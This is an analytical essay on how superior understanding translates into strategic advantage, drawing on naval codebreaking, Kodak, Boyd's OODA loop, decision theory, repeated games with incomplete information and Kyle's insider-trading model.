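# How Superior Understanding of an Environment Translates into Lasting Strategic Advantage

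## What does the theory claim?

Strategists, economists and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that an actor that understands its environment better than its rivals do will gain a lasting advantage over them. One example is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where five naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships. Shortly before the conference opened, Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a small American codebreaking office, broke the Japanese diplomatic code. It learned the lowest ratio of Japanese to American tonnage that Japan would accept, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* history series. Japan settled for three tons of these ships to America's five, less than its negotiators had sought, according to NSA's *Yardley and Yap*.

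In its weak form, the theory holds that, other things equal, an army or firm that understands its environment better than its rival will tend to do better. Almost nobody disputes this, but it is a modest claim, since the advantage could be tiny or brief. In its strong form, the theory holds that a big enough edge in understanding can outweigh a large shortage of men, money or weapons, and that the gains last. These two parts of the strong form need separate evidence, because a small force can win a battle by surprise and then lose the war to an enemy that has learned from the defeat.

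Versions of the theory differ considerably over what understanding can win. *The Art of War* (Sunzi, 1910, in Lionel Giles's translation) is a Chinese text more than two thousand years old. In it, Sunzi says foreknowledge lets a ruler achieve "things beyond the reach of ordinary men", but he also warns that a small force, however stubborn, eventually falls to a larger one. Boyd (2018), an American fighter pilot turned theorist, emphasizes speed in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefing slides. He argues that the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster can throw its enemy into confusion and collapse, as the outnumbered Mongols did.

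In *Strategic Factor Markets*, the management scholar Jay Barney (1986) argued that a firm can earn above-normal returns when it judges the future value of a resource better than other buyers do. He argued that firms gain this judgement by studying their own capabilities, and that studying the competitive environment gives no firm an edge. This is a problem for applying the theory directly to business. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described a much larger advantage, a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a superiority, in technology and other things, large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that the superiority required depends on the period, so a technology that could have enabled world conquest in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

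Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, doubts that cleverness achieves so much. In his preface to Finney's *On Strategy* (2020), a US Army primer, he writes that successful strategies often depend less on imagination than on having enough strength and applying it efficiently. A side with superior resources can survive mistakes. He adds that strategists feel most confident at the opening move, when they hope to surprise the opponent and so create a lasting advantage, but a move or two later the opponent may have surprises of its own. These points count against treating insight as a substitute for resources, but not against the weak form of the theory.

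### The terms

An environment model is an actor's picture of its surroundings, including its rivals. The actor uses this picture to predict the results of its actions. In 1921, Yardley's decrypts improved the part of the American model that predicted what Japan would do if the Americans refused to concede.

An actor's model of its environment is accurate to the extent that its predictions match what happens. It is fast to the extent that the actor corrects it soon after the world changes and gets the correction to someone who can use it. A model can be accurate but slow, like a census that is out of date by the time its tables appear, or fast but crude, like a scout's shouted warning. A lead in understanding is the gap between one actor's model and its rivals' in accuracy, speed or both. An actor can therefore lose its lead when its rivals improve their models, even if its own gets no worse.

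"Strategic advantage" is harder to define. The British government's 2021 review of defence and foreign policy used the phrase heavily, and the Ministry of Defence then commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to work out what it meant. Black, Dascalu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 40 academic works, assembled twelve historical case studies and held expert workshops for *Strategic advantage in a competitive age*. They found no agreed definition of "strategic advantage", or of "strategy", in government or in the academic literature. Some academic writers used "strategic advantage" for a desirable end state, such as a favourable international order, and others for a process, such as deterrence.

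The ministry's working definition of strategic advantage was an actor's relative ability to achieve its objectives in a given situation, compared with its competitors. Black and colleagues saw merit in this but thought it left out how far advantages depend on time and context, and did not separate an overall position of advantage from the strands that support it. They instead define it as a position in which an actor is more likely than others, hostile or friendly, to achieve its objectives, having shaped the competition in its own favour. They also describe a cycle by which actors reach this position. An actor first learns to understand a game whose rules keep changing, then rigs the odds, influences how others play, limits losses and seizes openings, before starting again.

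Because of the words "more likely", strategic advantage means having a better chance than a rival, so an actor can hold the advantage and still lose. It then makes sense to ask whether understanding raised that chance. If strategic advantage simply meant winning, the theory would risk being true by definition, since whoever won must have had the advantage.

An advantage is lasting if it persists after rivals have had time to notice it and respond. That may take seconds in trading, but it takes years for a navy that has to build ships. The experts Black and colleagues consulted thought that any single strand of advantage generally loses value over time, partly because adversaries act to counter it.

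### Four conditions

Better understanding of an environment leads to lasting advantage only if four conditions hold. The understanding must produce better predictions about something relevant to a decision. The actor must be able to use those predictions to act better. The action must improve the actor's position relative to its rivals, and that gain must persist after the rivals respond.

A hypothetical example shows how each can fail. A ferry firm with two boats competes with a much larger company across a river mouth. Its captain has studied the currents for years, knows the sandbanks better than anyone, and concludes that the main channel will silt up within two years.

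- **Prediction.** Whether the channel stays open turns out to depend on the dredging budget, about which she knows no more than anyone else. Her model of the river is the best there is, and it gives her no better forecast on the one point that matters.
- **Action.** She is right about the silt, but her firm cannot afford a berth at the deep-water pier, and it watches the channel close along with everybody else. Sunzi has a line for this: "One may know how to conquer without being able to do it."
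- **Relative gain.** She persuades the harbour authority to build a new pier in time, and the larger company uses it too. Both firms are better off. The larger one, with more boats, gains more.
- **Persistence.** She moves to deep water a season early and takes half the passengers. The larger company's managers see the queue, rent the next berth and cut their fares, and by the following summer the two firms' shares are back where they began.

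In the second version, the firm lacked a complement, something that makes understanding more useful, such as capital, force, trusted staff or the authority to act. Poor and weak actors tend to have few complements. This is a particular problem for the strong form, which is a claim about what such actors can do.

The strong form of the theory requires all four conditions to hold at once. If, for illustration, each one holds 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have held, then all four hold in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even then, the gain must be large enough to make up for the material inferiority. The weak form does not require persistence.

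### A lead and the position won with it

In another version of the ferry story, the captain signs an exclusive twenty-year lease on the only deep-water berth before anyone else suspects that the channel will close. When it closes two years later, her forecast is worth nothing because anyone can see the sandbank at low tide, but she has exclusive use of the berth for another eighteen years.

The lease is a position that an actor wins by using its lead and may keep after the lead is gone. It can be territory, capital, a treaty, a technology or a body of customers. Black and colleagues draw a related distinction between advantage *in* an area, which an actor values for its own sake, and advantage *through* an area, which the actor uses to improve its standing more widely.

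The naval ratio agreed at Washington outlasted the intelligence lead that helped to win it. The Cipher Bureau operated only from 1919 to 1929 (Nedved, 2023). Yardley then wrote a tell-all book that seriously affected communications security in many countries, including the United States, according to NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection*. The naval treaties stayed in force until 1936, about seven years after the bureau closed, and ended when Japan backed out. A treaty is vulnerable as a strategic position because the losing side can leave if it is willing to bear the consequences.

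Eastman Kodak's lead in knowing how to make film lasted longer than its market position. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Willy Shih, who ran the company's consumer digital division, describes how Kodak made colour film. It coated plastic rolls 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet per minute, in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the expertise and scale to compete seriously. Kodak lost its customers because digital cameras used general-purpose electronic parts that a good engineer could buy and put together, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

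Kodak also shows prediction without effective action. Shih says senior managers tracked how fast digital was replacing film, but the company's skills and factories suited a different business. Shih was a participant, and Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, disagrees with him. In a comment under Shih's article, Waybright wrote that before Shih arrived, the company had pursued digital only where it would not reduce film sales, though the engineers could see what was coming. In both accounts, someone at Kodak had the right forecast, but the company could not or would not act on it effectively.

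### Why famous cases are hard to read

Much of the argument for the strong form rests on striking examples, and these can mislead.

People remember winners. Suppose a hundred weak commanders stake everything on knowing the ground better than a stronger enemy, ten of them win, and chroniclers write up only those ten. Their readers will conclude that insight beats numbers, even though it lost nine times out of ten. Even careful researchers have trouble avoiding this bias. Government offices picked the twelve cases in the RAND Europe study from a longer list, partly for their interest to the ministry, and Black and colleagues say that the twelve are not a comprehensive sample. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Sunzi remarks that the best fighter wins so easily that his victories bring him no reputation for wisdom. If he is right, some of the theory's best evidence was never written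 up.

Results also affect what people later believe about who understood the situation, making winners look far-sighted and losers look blind. Shih rejects the popular account of Kodak's decline, in which managers failed to see digital photography coming. If a historian infers understanding from the result, that result cannot also count as evidence that understanding brings an advantage. A fair test needs a measure of understanding from before the outcome, such as a forecast on file or a decrypted telegram.

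Understanding usually arrives together with wealth and force, which makes its contribution hard to separate from theirs. Boyd lists superior intelligence among the Mongols' advantages over their enemies, but he also lists superior mobility, communications and leadership, and he offers no way of telling how much each contributed. The Cipher Bureau's other success of the same period presents the same problem. The United States was disputing Japan's control of Yap, a Pacific island where several undersea cables met. According to NSA, decrypts showed that Japan was eager to settle and that Britain and France were starting to abandon it, and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pressed his case and got what he wanted over the cable to Guam. But NSA attributes the loss of British and French support to American financial power, which Hughes would have had even without the decrypts. Black and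 colleagues found no single "game-changer" in any of their twelve cases.

Secrecy hides evidence both for and against the theory. A government that reads a rival's telegrams has strong reason to conceal it, so outsiders attribute its success to skilful bargaining. It has as much reason to conceal missed warnings and false reports. Three of the Yap decrypts were apparently still unavailable to the public when NSA's historians wrote about them. Outsiders can't tell whether the hidden cases would, on balance, support or weaken the theory. The people who recount the known cases also have an interest in them, since the Army helped pay for Yardley's bureau and NSA does the same kind of work today.

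Black and colleagues add that history offers no counterfactual to measure against. This matters for the Washington conference, where the Americans learned from decrypted Japanese telegrams how hard they could push. Japan might have come down to the same naval ratio even if nobody had read its telegrams, since Tokyo had already told its ambassadors that it could accept that ratio.

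## How much is a more accurate or faster picture worth?

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of a piece of information is the expected gain from choosing with it rather than without it. If the American delegates at the Washington conference would have demanded the same ratio without the decrypted Japanese telegrams, and held out for it just as long, then the telegrams were worth nothing to them in that negotiation, however good the translations. Nobody can rerun the conference without the decrypts to find out.

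### Information and the choice it changes

Suppose a firm has to build a plant before it knows whether demand will be high or low, and thinks the two equally likely. Its profits, in millions of dollars, depend on what it builds:

| | High demand | Low demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Small plant | 30 | 20 | 25 |

Without a forecast, the firm builds the small plant and expects 25. If it could foresee demand perfectly, it would build large before a boom and small before a slump, and average (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 35, which is the most any forecast can be worth.

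Real forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one is right 80 per cent of the time, in booms and slumps alike. When he predicts high demand, the large plant earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68 on average, and the small one 28. When he predicts low demand, the small plant earns 22 and the large one loses 28. A firm that follows his advice averages 45, compared with 25 without it, so the advice is worth 20.

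A less accurate forecaster may be worth nothing. If he is right with probability p, then after he predicts high demand, the large plant earns 160p − 60 on average and the small one earns 20 + 10p. These are equal when p is 8/15, or about 53 per cent. Below that, the firm should build the small plant whatever he predicts, so his forecast never changes the choice, even if it is slightly better than a coin toss. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.75 million.

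The same forecaster can also be worth 20 to one firm and nothing to another. A firm with good reason to put the probability of high demand at 90 per cent would plan to build large. If the 80 per cent forecaster then predicted low demand, that probability would fall only to about 69 per cent, and the large plant would still be the better bet by a wide margin. A third firm, which cannot borrow enough to build large, would gain nothing even from perfect foresight, because it lacks the necessary complement, capital. The value of a lead in understanding therefore depends on whether the better picture would change a choice the actor is able to make, and on how much is at stake in that choice.

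### When is one source better than another?

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker. Source A is more informative than source B, in his sense, if someone with A could produce B by adding noise. For instance, the firm with the 80 per cent forecaster could produce a 65 per cent forecast by reversing a random quarter of his predictions (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65).

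Blackwell proved that if source B is a noisier version of source A, a single decision-maker never does worse, on average, with A than with B, whatever its payoffs and prior beliefs. Anyone with A can scramble it and then do exactly what a user of B would have done. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if A serves every possible decision-maker at least as well as B does, then B must be a noisier version of A.

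In many pairs of sources, neither passes this test against the other. Suppose one adviser never predicts a boom that fails to arrive but misses half of the real ones. Another predicts every boom but also mistakes half of the slumps for booms. To the firm in the table, the first adviser is worth 17.5 and the second 15. If the large plant would lose only 20 in a slump instead of 60, the first is worth 2.5 and the second 10. This is a problem for any theory about who "understands the environment better". One army may be good at spotting real attacks and its enemy good at dismissing false alarms, and which of them is ahead depends on what each has to decide.

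Blackwell's guarantee also requires that the information is free, that the user interprets it correctly, and that nobody else changes their behaviour because of it. The last condition rarely holds between rivals.

### When others react

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that a free and accurate public forecast can leave everyone worse off. For example, two farmers will each harvest 100 sacks if their own field stays dry and none if it floods. They know that exactly one field will flood, with equal odds. They agree to split the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50 sacks.

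Now suppose that, before they sign, a forecaster announces which field will flood. The farmer with the dry field no longer has any reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, instead of a certain 50. If a farmer's satisfaction rises with the square root of her harvest, that gamble is worth the same to her as 25 certain sacks. The forecast has halved the value of each farmer's prospects without saving any crops. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect. The forecast might still have been worth having if the farmers had time to dig a drain.

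Secret information works differently. Suppose only one farmer hears the forecast and her neighbour suspects nothing. She signs when her own field will flood and makes an excuse when it won't. She now averages 75 sacks and her neighbour 25, out of the same total of 100. Hirshleifer stressed this difference between information's value to its holder and its value to society. Her gain still counts in a theory about rivals because it comes from her neighbour's share.

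But this works only while the neighbour doesn't know she has a forecast. Once he finds out, he can work out that she offers to share only when his field is the dry one, and he will refuse. Neither of them can then insure, and she is worse off than if she had no forecast and he knew that. An actor can therefore lose because its rivals know that it is better informed.

### Boyd's loop

Boyd, the fighter pilot whose briefings appeared above, started from a setting where, unlike in the plant and farm examples, the situation changes while people think. In his model, an actor observes its surroundings, orients itself by fitting what it sees into a picture of the situation, decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, so the actor has to observe again. Writers on strategy call this the OODA loop, after the initials of the four steps.

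In INFORMS's *Agility wins* (2010), the consultant Douglas Samuelson traces the idea to Boyd's study of air combat in the Korean War, where American F-86 fighters did consistently well against MiG-15s. Boyd concluded that armament, speed, manoeuvrability and training could not account for the results. The F-86's cockpit gave a much wider view, so its pilot could better see where his opponent was and where he might go next. Samuelson gives no figures to show how much the cockpit mattered.

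Boyd generalized from this that a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's loop. He expected the slower side's collapse to begin when its picture of the situation went out of date. By the time the slower side has formed a view and acted on it, the faster side has changed the situation again, so the slower side overreacts to some events and underreacts to others. Boyd wanted commanders to shorten the time they needed to act and lengthen the time the enemy needed, by moving quickly and by obscuring what the enemy could see.

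Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop. It is close to the environment model described above but broader, because Boyd included genetic heritage, cultural tradition and previous experience as well as new information. Orientation shapes what people notice, which options occur to them and how they carry out those they choose.

Boyd first drew the loop in 1995, two years before his death, and his sketch is more complicated than a circle. Feedback paths carry the results of decisions and actions back to observation. Two more arrows start at orientation and bypass the decision. One goes to action, because trained people often act on their reading of a situation without deliberating. The other goes back to observation, because people look for what they expect to see. Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", so each action also tests the actor's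 picture of the situation.

The arrow back to observation is a weak point in the OODA loop. *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020) describes how an organisation's beliefs can steer it towards data that confirm them. This strengthens the beliefs, which then narrow the search further. Boyd's circle called this "incestuous amplification". Richards thinks it is practically impossible to cure from the inside, because all the data the organisation collects seem to support its beliefs.

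Boyd published almost nothing, so later writers had to reconstruct much of the theory. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) contains transcripts of his lectures and a primer by Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore. Brown and Osinga argue that Boyd's main subject was adaptation, which meant keeping one's own ability to adjust while taking away the enemy's. That requires several ways of seeing a situation, because a force with a single doctrine is easy to predict. It also requires the means to act on what one learns.

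### How long should one look before acting?

A simple model shows what Boyd's argument about tempo gets right and where it needs care. A staff wants to know where an enemy column is on a road. It has a stack of photographs, all from the same moment, and each one gives the position with a typical error of s kilometres. Averaging the readings cancels out some of the error. If the staff gets through r photographs a day for d days, the remaining variance (the average squared error) is s²/(rd). Meanwhile the column wanders at random, and each day adds σ² to the variance. When the staff finally acts, its total error is

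s²/(rd) + σ²d.

The first term shrinks as the staff works longer, and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when the delay d equals s/(σ√r), where the two terms are equal and add up to 2sσ/√r.

With s = 4, σ = 1 and one photograph a day, the best delay is 4 days and the error is 4 + 4 = 8, or a typical miss of about 2.8 kilometres. Acting after either one day or sixteen would leave an error of 17. The table shows how the answer changes with the staff's capacity and the pace of events.

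| Readings per day (r) | Daily drift (σ) | Best delay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 days | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 days | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 days | 16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16 days | 2 |

The second row supports Boyd. A staff that can analyse four photographs a day acts in half the time and with half the error, so it does not have to choose between speed and accuracy. But it is fast because of its capacity. If a staff that can analyse only one photograph a day copies the two-day tempo, its error rises from 8 to 10, so it would do better to act more slowly.

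The third row comes closest to Boyd's central claim. The enemy causes part of the drift, so a side that moves twice as unpredictably doubles its opponent's error, even if the opponent makes the best response, which is to hurry. In the fourth row, events move slowly, so the patient side is right to wait.

The formula leaves out systematic error, which comes from a bad orientation. Suppose a deception has convinced the faster staff that the column is 3 kilometres from its true position. All of its photographs are now misleading in the same direction, so averaging does not help. Its error rises by 3² = 9 to 13, while the error of its slower, undeceived opponent is still 8.

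The model also assumes that the staff works from one set of photographs until it acts. If new readings kept arriving and the staff weighed each one against its current estimate, the error could fall by roughly half, to about 4 with one reading a day. This continuous updating is closer to Boyd's 1995 sketch than to the popular picture of four steps in a circle.

### Boyd's critics and defenders

Boyd supported his theory with a long survey of military history, but critics doubt that the survey proves much. Brown and Osinga, who admire him, summarize the objections. Critics say he relied on secondary sources, showed confirmation bias and never tested the OODA loop as a hypothesis. They also object that he stretched an idea from air combat to cover land war and grand strategy, and supported it with theorems from physics and mathematics that have no clear bearing on armies.

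The novelist and former infantry officer Tom Kratman, in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, attacks the analogy between a fighter pilot and a general. A pilot who loses an eye has probably lost the fight, but a general who loses one per cent of his corps asks for replacements and carries on. An aircraft does what its pilot tells it, while mud, disease and fear can keep soldiers from carrying out a general's orders. The general also usually cannot see his enemy, as a pilot usually can. These differences matter because Boyd's mechanism needs the slower side to fall apart, and a large army can absorb a good deal of confusion before it does.

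Kratman also examines battles that Boyd's followers cite. At Leuctra in 371 BC, the Thebans beat Sparta by massing their left wing fifty ranks deep and holding back the rest of their line. Kratman argues that men cannot march in so deep a column without practice, so the Theban commander must have settled the plan beforehand. The last decision on the field was the order to advance. The Thebans won with a better idea and did not need to go through Boyd's decision loop faster than the Spartans.

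This seems right about Leuctra, but it weakens William Lind's argument more than Boyd's. Lind's *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* uses the battle to support the theory. Boyd's slides present it as an example of uneven concentration of force, and he remarks that we learn little about fear and doubt from such battles. Leuctra also suggests that an army with an accurate picture prepared in advance can win without any advantage in tempo.

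Defenders can cite some statistics. Richards cites work by the military scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that since 1900 the larger force has won about 60 per cent of the time and the more technologically advanced one about half. Size and technology therefore leave much unexplained, but this doesn't show that tempo or orientation explains the rest, since training, terrain, morale and luck could too.

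A different objection is that armies do not work in loops at all. The British officer Jim Storr reasoned that if a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, its loop should take 36 hours. But divisions in the Gulf War and elsewhere reacted far faster. Storr concluded that "There is no OODA loop" because observation, orientation and action are continuous, while commanders make decisions occasionally.

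Boyd's defenders reply that Storr refuted a diagram Boyd never drew. Brown and Osinga point out that Boyd described many loops at once, with quick loops at lower levels of command nested inside slower ones at higher levels. This answers Storr, but Boyd is partly to blame for the popular version. Richards, who turned the 1995 sketch into a computer graphic for Boyd, says he informally described the loop for about twenty years as something very like a circle. By Richards's count, the phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five of the 319 slides Boyd made before that last briefing, and none of the five defines it. Brown and Osinga grant that Boyd often suggested going through the cycle faster than the opponent.

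#### Speed and quickness

Many military writers now worry about making bad decisions quickly. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) warns that when information or orientation is flawed, faster processing may only hasten a bad decision. In *Shaping and Adapting* (2015), Paul Tremblay, then a Marine major, complains that an over-simplified reading of Boyd has led to a growing emphasis on absolute speed and efficiency, rather than on speed relative to the enemy and on effectiveness.

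The fullest reply is *Speed versus Quickness* (Spinney, 2025), a note that Chuck Spinney, a close associate of Boyd, wrote in 2015 and Richards later posted on his own website. Spinney imagines two adversaries, A and B, of which B normally goes through its loop faster. Over several months, A plants clues that it will attack at one place while planning to attack at another. A can also see how far B believes the clues, and adjusts them. When the attack comes, B reacts at once and rushes the wrong way. Spinney says Boyd would have called A the quicker side, even though B was faster, because A controlled the pace and shape of events.

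Spinney's real example is the Normandy landing of June 1944. The Allies created a phantom army under General Patton to suggest that they would land near Calais, and they could check whether the Germans believed it by reading coded German messages. German units were quicker tactically, but Hitler and his high command held back armoured reinforcements long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. The advantage was fragile. Six months later the Germans used secure land lines to organise their Ardennes offensive, which took the Allies by complete surprise.

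Larry Kummer (2025), in *A few thoughts on “Speed versus Quickness”*, sees little evidence that the Normandy deception meaningfully affected German deployments, and gives more weight to Hitler's bizarre command structure. Word of the landing arrived at about 6 a.m., Hitler heard it at around noon, and he released the tanks that afternoon. Kummer says we can only guess what a few hours would have changed. That is fair about the first day, but the deception was also supposed to keep German divisions near Calais in the following weeks, which his timetable doesn't cover.

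Richards makes a similar case from business. In the late 1970s Honda and Yamaha fought for the Japanese motorcycle market, and over 18 months Honda introduced 113 new models to Yamaha's 37. Richards argues that Honda won because each launch taught it more about what buyers found fresh and attractive, and about how to shape their taste. The number of launches alone was not decisive, in his view, since customers might have ignored all 113. In the model above, each launch is a reading, and Honda took about three times as many as Yamaha. Tempo was therefore more important than Richards allows, though only because Honda learned from each reading. His only measure of that learning is Honda's success.

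The same difficulty affects the defence as a whole. Richards writes that a side that confuses and paralyses its enemy is operating inside the enemy's loop, however one draws the loop. Spinney calls A quicker because A had the initiative. If being "inside the loop" means throwing the enemy off balance, it cannot also explain why the enemy was thrown off balance. The crude version of the theory, that the faster cycle wins, is easy to test, and Spinney's and Richards's examples count against it. A fair test of the richer version would again need a record of what each side believed before the fighting.

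#### Slow wars

Boyd's emphasis on tempo fits poorly with wars in which one side is willing to wait. In a comment Richards posted under Kummer's piece, Lind suggests that a very slow OODA loop may sometimes beat a fast one. He writes that the Taliban's loop was "almost geologic", but that the Americans needed the war to end and the Taliban did not. Spinney quotes a similar North Vietnamese saying: the Americans may control the clocks, but "we control the time".

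Spinney attributes part of the guerrillas' strength to the better orientation they get from their links with the local population, which would be a lead in understanding. Lind argues instead that a side able to fight for generations can outlast one that eventually has to go home, even if both understand the war equally well. Tempo cannot always spare an army a contest of sheer resources either. Thomas Greenwood and Frank Hoffman, who call themselves avowed supporters of manoeuvre warfare, note in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that battles of attrition, which Boyd despised, are sometimes unavoidable.

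### "Decision advantage" in 2026

American military writers have carried Boyd's ideas over into the phrase "decision advantage". *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), one of two essays on the subject that the National Defense University published in August 2026, starts from the usual definition of observing, orienting, deciding and acting more skilfully and rapidly than an adversary. It argues that this is no longer enough in "cognitive warfare", the contest over what people perceive and believe, because beliefs keep changing while a headquarters decides. A decision based on a single assessment may be out of date by the time the headquarters carries it out, but a slower process meant to keep up with events may miss the moment to act. The essay therefore argues that decision advantage depends on keeping pace with the environment as well as on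 speed.

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting AI systems observe, orient and act at machine speed within limits that people set, and sample the environment far more often than a human staff could. People would still make the decisions. Murray and colleagues accept that letting AI decide as well would keep the system better synchronized, but they consider the loss of accountability for the use of force unacceptable. The essays present diagrams and arguments but no trials or measurements.

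James Davitch, in *Building the Mental Golden Dome*, reports that the Joint Warfighting Concept, which guides the design of future American forces, makes a related idea, "cognitive advantage", a prerequisite for victory. He complains that military doctrine has not defined its defensive side, by which he means protecting one's own forces from attempts to distort their perception and judgement. Faster sampling would not protect them if the enemy were planting what their sensors pick up, as in Spinney's example.

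The photograph model gives a rough estimate of how much the time people take to decide adds to the error. Suppose they need three days to approve an action after the analysis is finished, and the column drifts as before. The wait adds 3 to the error, so the lowest total error is 11 with one reading a day, 7 with four, and 3.8 with a hundred. At a hundred readings a day, most of the remaining error comes from the wait.

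## Why does an advantage in understanding fade?

Real rivals often find out that they are being watched, unlike the enemy commander in the photograph model, whose column wanders at random. A lead in understanding can fade for four reasons: an actor reveals what it knows by using it, rivals copy it, rivals change their behaviour, and the opportunity runs out. These often happen together, but at different speeds, and secrecy protects against only some of them.

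### Using information reveals it

In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied opponents who play the same game many times, though only one of them knows which game it is. The examples below come from the survey *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018), with small changes and added stories.

A company keeps its goods in one of two warehouses, north or south, with equal odds. A burglar knows which one, but the night guard does not. Each night she breaks into one warehouse while he watches one. She gains 1 if she breaks into the warehouse with the goods while he is at the other, and he wants to minimize her gains. In the morning he can see which lock she broke, but nobody counts the stock until the end of the year.

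| Burglar's choice | Goods north, guard south | Goods north, guard north | Goods south, guard south | Goods south, guard north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because she knows where the goods are, she can average 1/2 on a single night. If she did not know, she would pick the right warehouse half the time, and the guard would be at the other warehouse half of those times, so she would average 1/4.

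Over a year, her knowledge gains her almost nothing. If she goes straight to the goods on the first night, the guard sees the broken lock, works out where they are, and stands there every night afterwards. She would do better to choose a warehouse by coin toss each night, as if she knew nothing, and average 1/4. If she goes to the right warehouse on only 60 per cent of nights, she averages 0.3 until the guard spots the pattern, and nothing once he moves there for good. No strategy raises her long-run average above 1/4. Over a limited number of nights she can do a little better, because the guard needs time to learn. The proof implies that over T nights her average can exceed 1/4 by at most 1/√T, which is 0.1 for 100 nights and 0.01 for 10,000.

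Now take a smuggler who hides her goods each night in one of two barns, while an inspector searches one. One barn has a hiding place so good that no search would find it, and only she knows which barn that is. She loses 1 if she uses the ordinary barn on a night when he searches it. If she didn't know either, she would lose 1/4 a night on average. Because she does know, she uses the safe barn every night and loses nothing. The inspector soon works out which barn is safe, but he can do nothing about it, so her advantage of 1/4 a night is permanent.

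How long an advantage in understanding lasts depends more on whether it requires the other side's ignorance than on how much its holder knows. A burglar, for example, profits only while the guard is ignorant, but a smuggler does not need the inspector to be ignorant.

#### The general result

Let p be the probability that the uninformed player gives to one of the two possible games, and let u(p) be the value of a single round in which the informed player ignores what she knows. For the burglar, u(p) = p(1 − p), and for the smuggler, u(p) = −p(1 − p). Aumann and Maschler proved that as the number of rounds T grows, the value of the game per round, v_T(p), approaches the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. In symbols,

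lim v_T(p) = cav u(p) = max Σ λₛu(pₛ),

where the maximum is over all ways of writing p as a weighted average Σ λₛpₛ, with weights λₛ that are not negative and add up to 1.

A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. The burglar's u is concave, with its peak at 1/4, so in the long run she gains nothing from her knowledge. The smuggler's u is 0 at both ends and dips below 0 in between, so the smallest concave function above it is the flat line at 0.

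In the formula, the informed player can shift her opponent's belief from p to pₛ with probability λₛ by letting her moves depend on what she knows. She chooses how far to shift it, but the possible new beliefs must average to p. After that she plays as if she knew no more than he does, and gets u(pₛ).

Sometimes she benefits from revealing only part of what she knows. In a third example, she chooses Top or Bottom, he chooses Left, Middle or Right, and games A and B are equally likely.

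| | A: Left | A: Middle | A: Right | B: Left | B: Middle | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The informed player's opponent can hold her average payoff to 0 if she reveals the game, by playing Middle in A or Left in B, and also if she reveals nothing, by playing Right. Her best plan is to choose a row at random before the first round, picking Top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B, and then play that row in every round. When he sees Top, he thinks game A is 75 per cent likely, and none of his columns then holds her average below 1.

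These results assume that the opponent sees every move and that the secret never changes. If the opponent sees past moves imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) shows this for a series of opponents who each play only briefly. And if the company moved its goods at random every day and the burglar always found out where, she would average 1/2 every night, because the guard could learn nothing about today from yesterday's broken lock. A source that keeps supplying new information can therefore be worth far more than one good secret. The American delegates at the Washington conference were closer to playing a single round, where an informed player does best to act on everything they know.

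### How a trader gives herself away

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much an informed trader reveals in a market. His model has an insider who knows what a share will be worth, "noise traders" who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and market makers who set the price and fill the orders. The market makers see only the total of all orders. Competition forces them to set the price at the share's expected value given that total, so they break even on average.

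Suppose the market makers expect the share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider knows it is worth $110. In equilibrium she buys 100 shares for every dollar of underpricing, so she buys 1,000, and the market makers raise the price by half a cent for each share of net buying. On average she pays $105 and makes $5 a share, or $5,000. She would make $3,750 on average if she bought either 500 shares at about $102.50 each or 1,500 at about $107.50.

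The market makers raise the price by half a cent for each share of net buying because they guess how much of it comes from the insider. Her orders and the noise traders' orders each have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, so when the market makers see net buying of 1,000 shares, their best guess is that 500 came from her. She would buy 500 only if the share were worth $5 more than expected, so they add $5 to the price.

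In general, if σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's value and σᵤ that of the noise traders' orders, each share of net buying raises the price by σᵥ/(2σᵤ), and the insider's expected profit is σᵥσᵤ/2. Half of her private information reaches the price, in the sense that the trade halves the market makers' uncertainty about the value, measured as variance, from 100 to 50 in the example.

More noise trading raises her expected profit but doesn't hide more of what she knows. If the noise traders' orders vary twice as much, she trades twice as much and expects to make $10,000. Her orders still make up half of the variation in total orders, so the market makers still learn half of what she knows.

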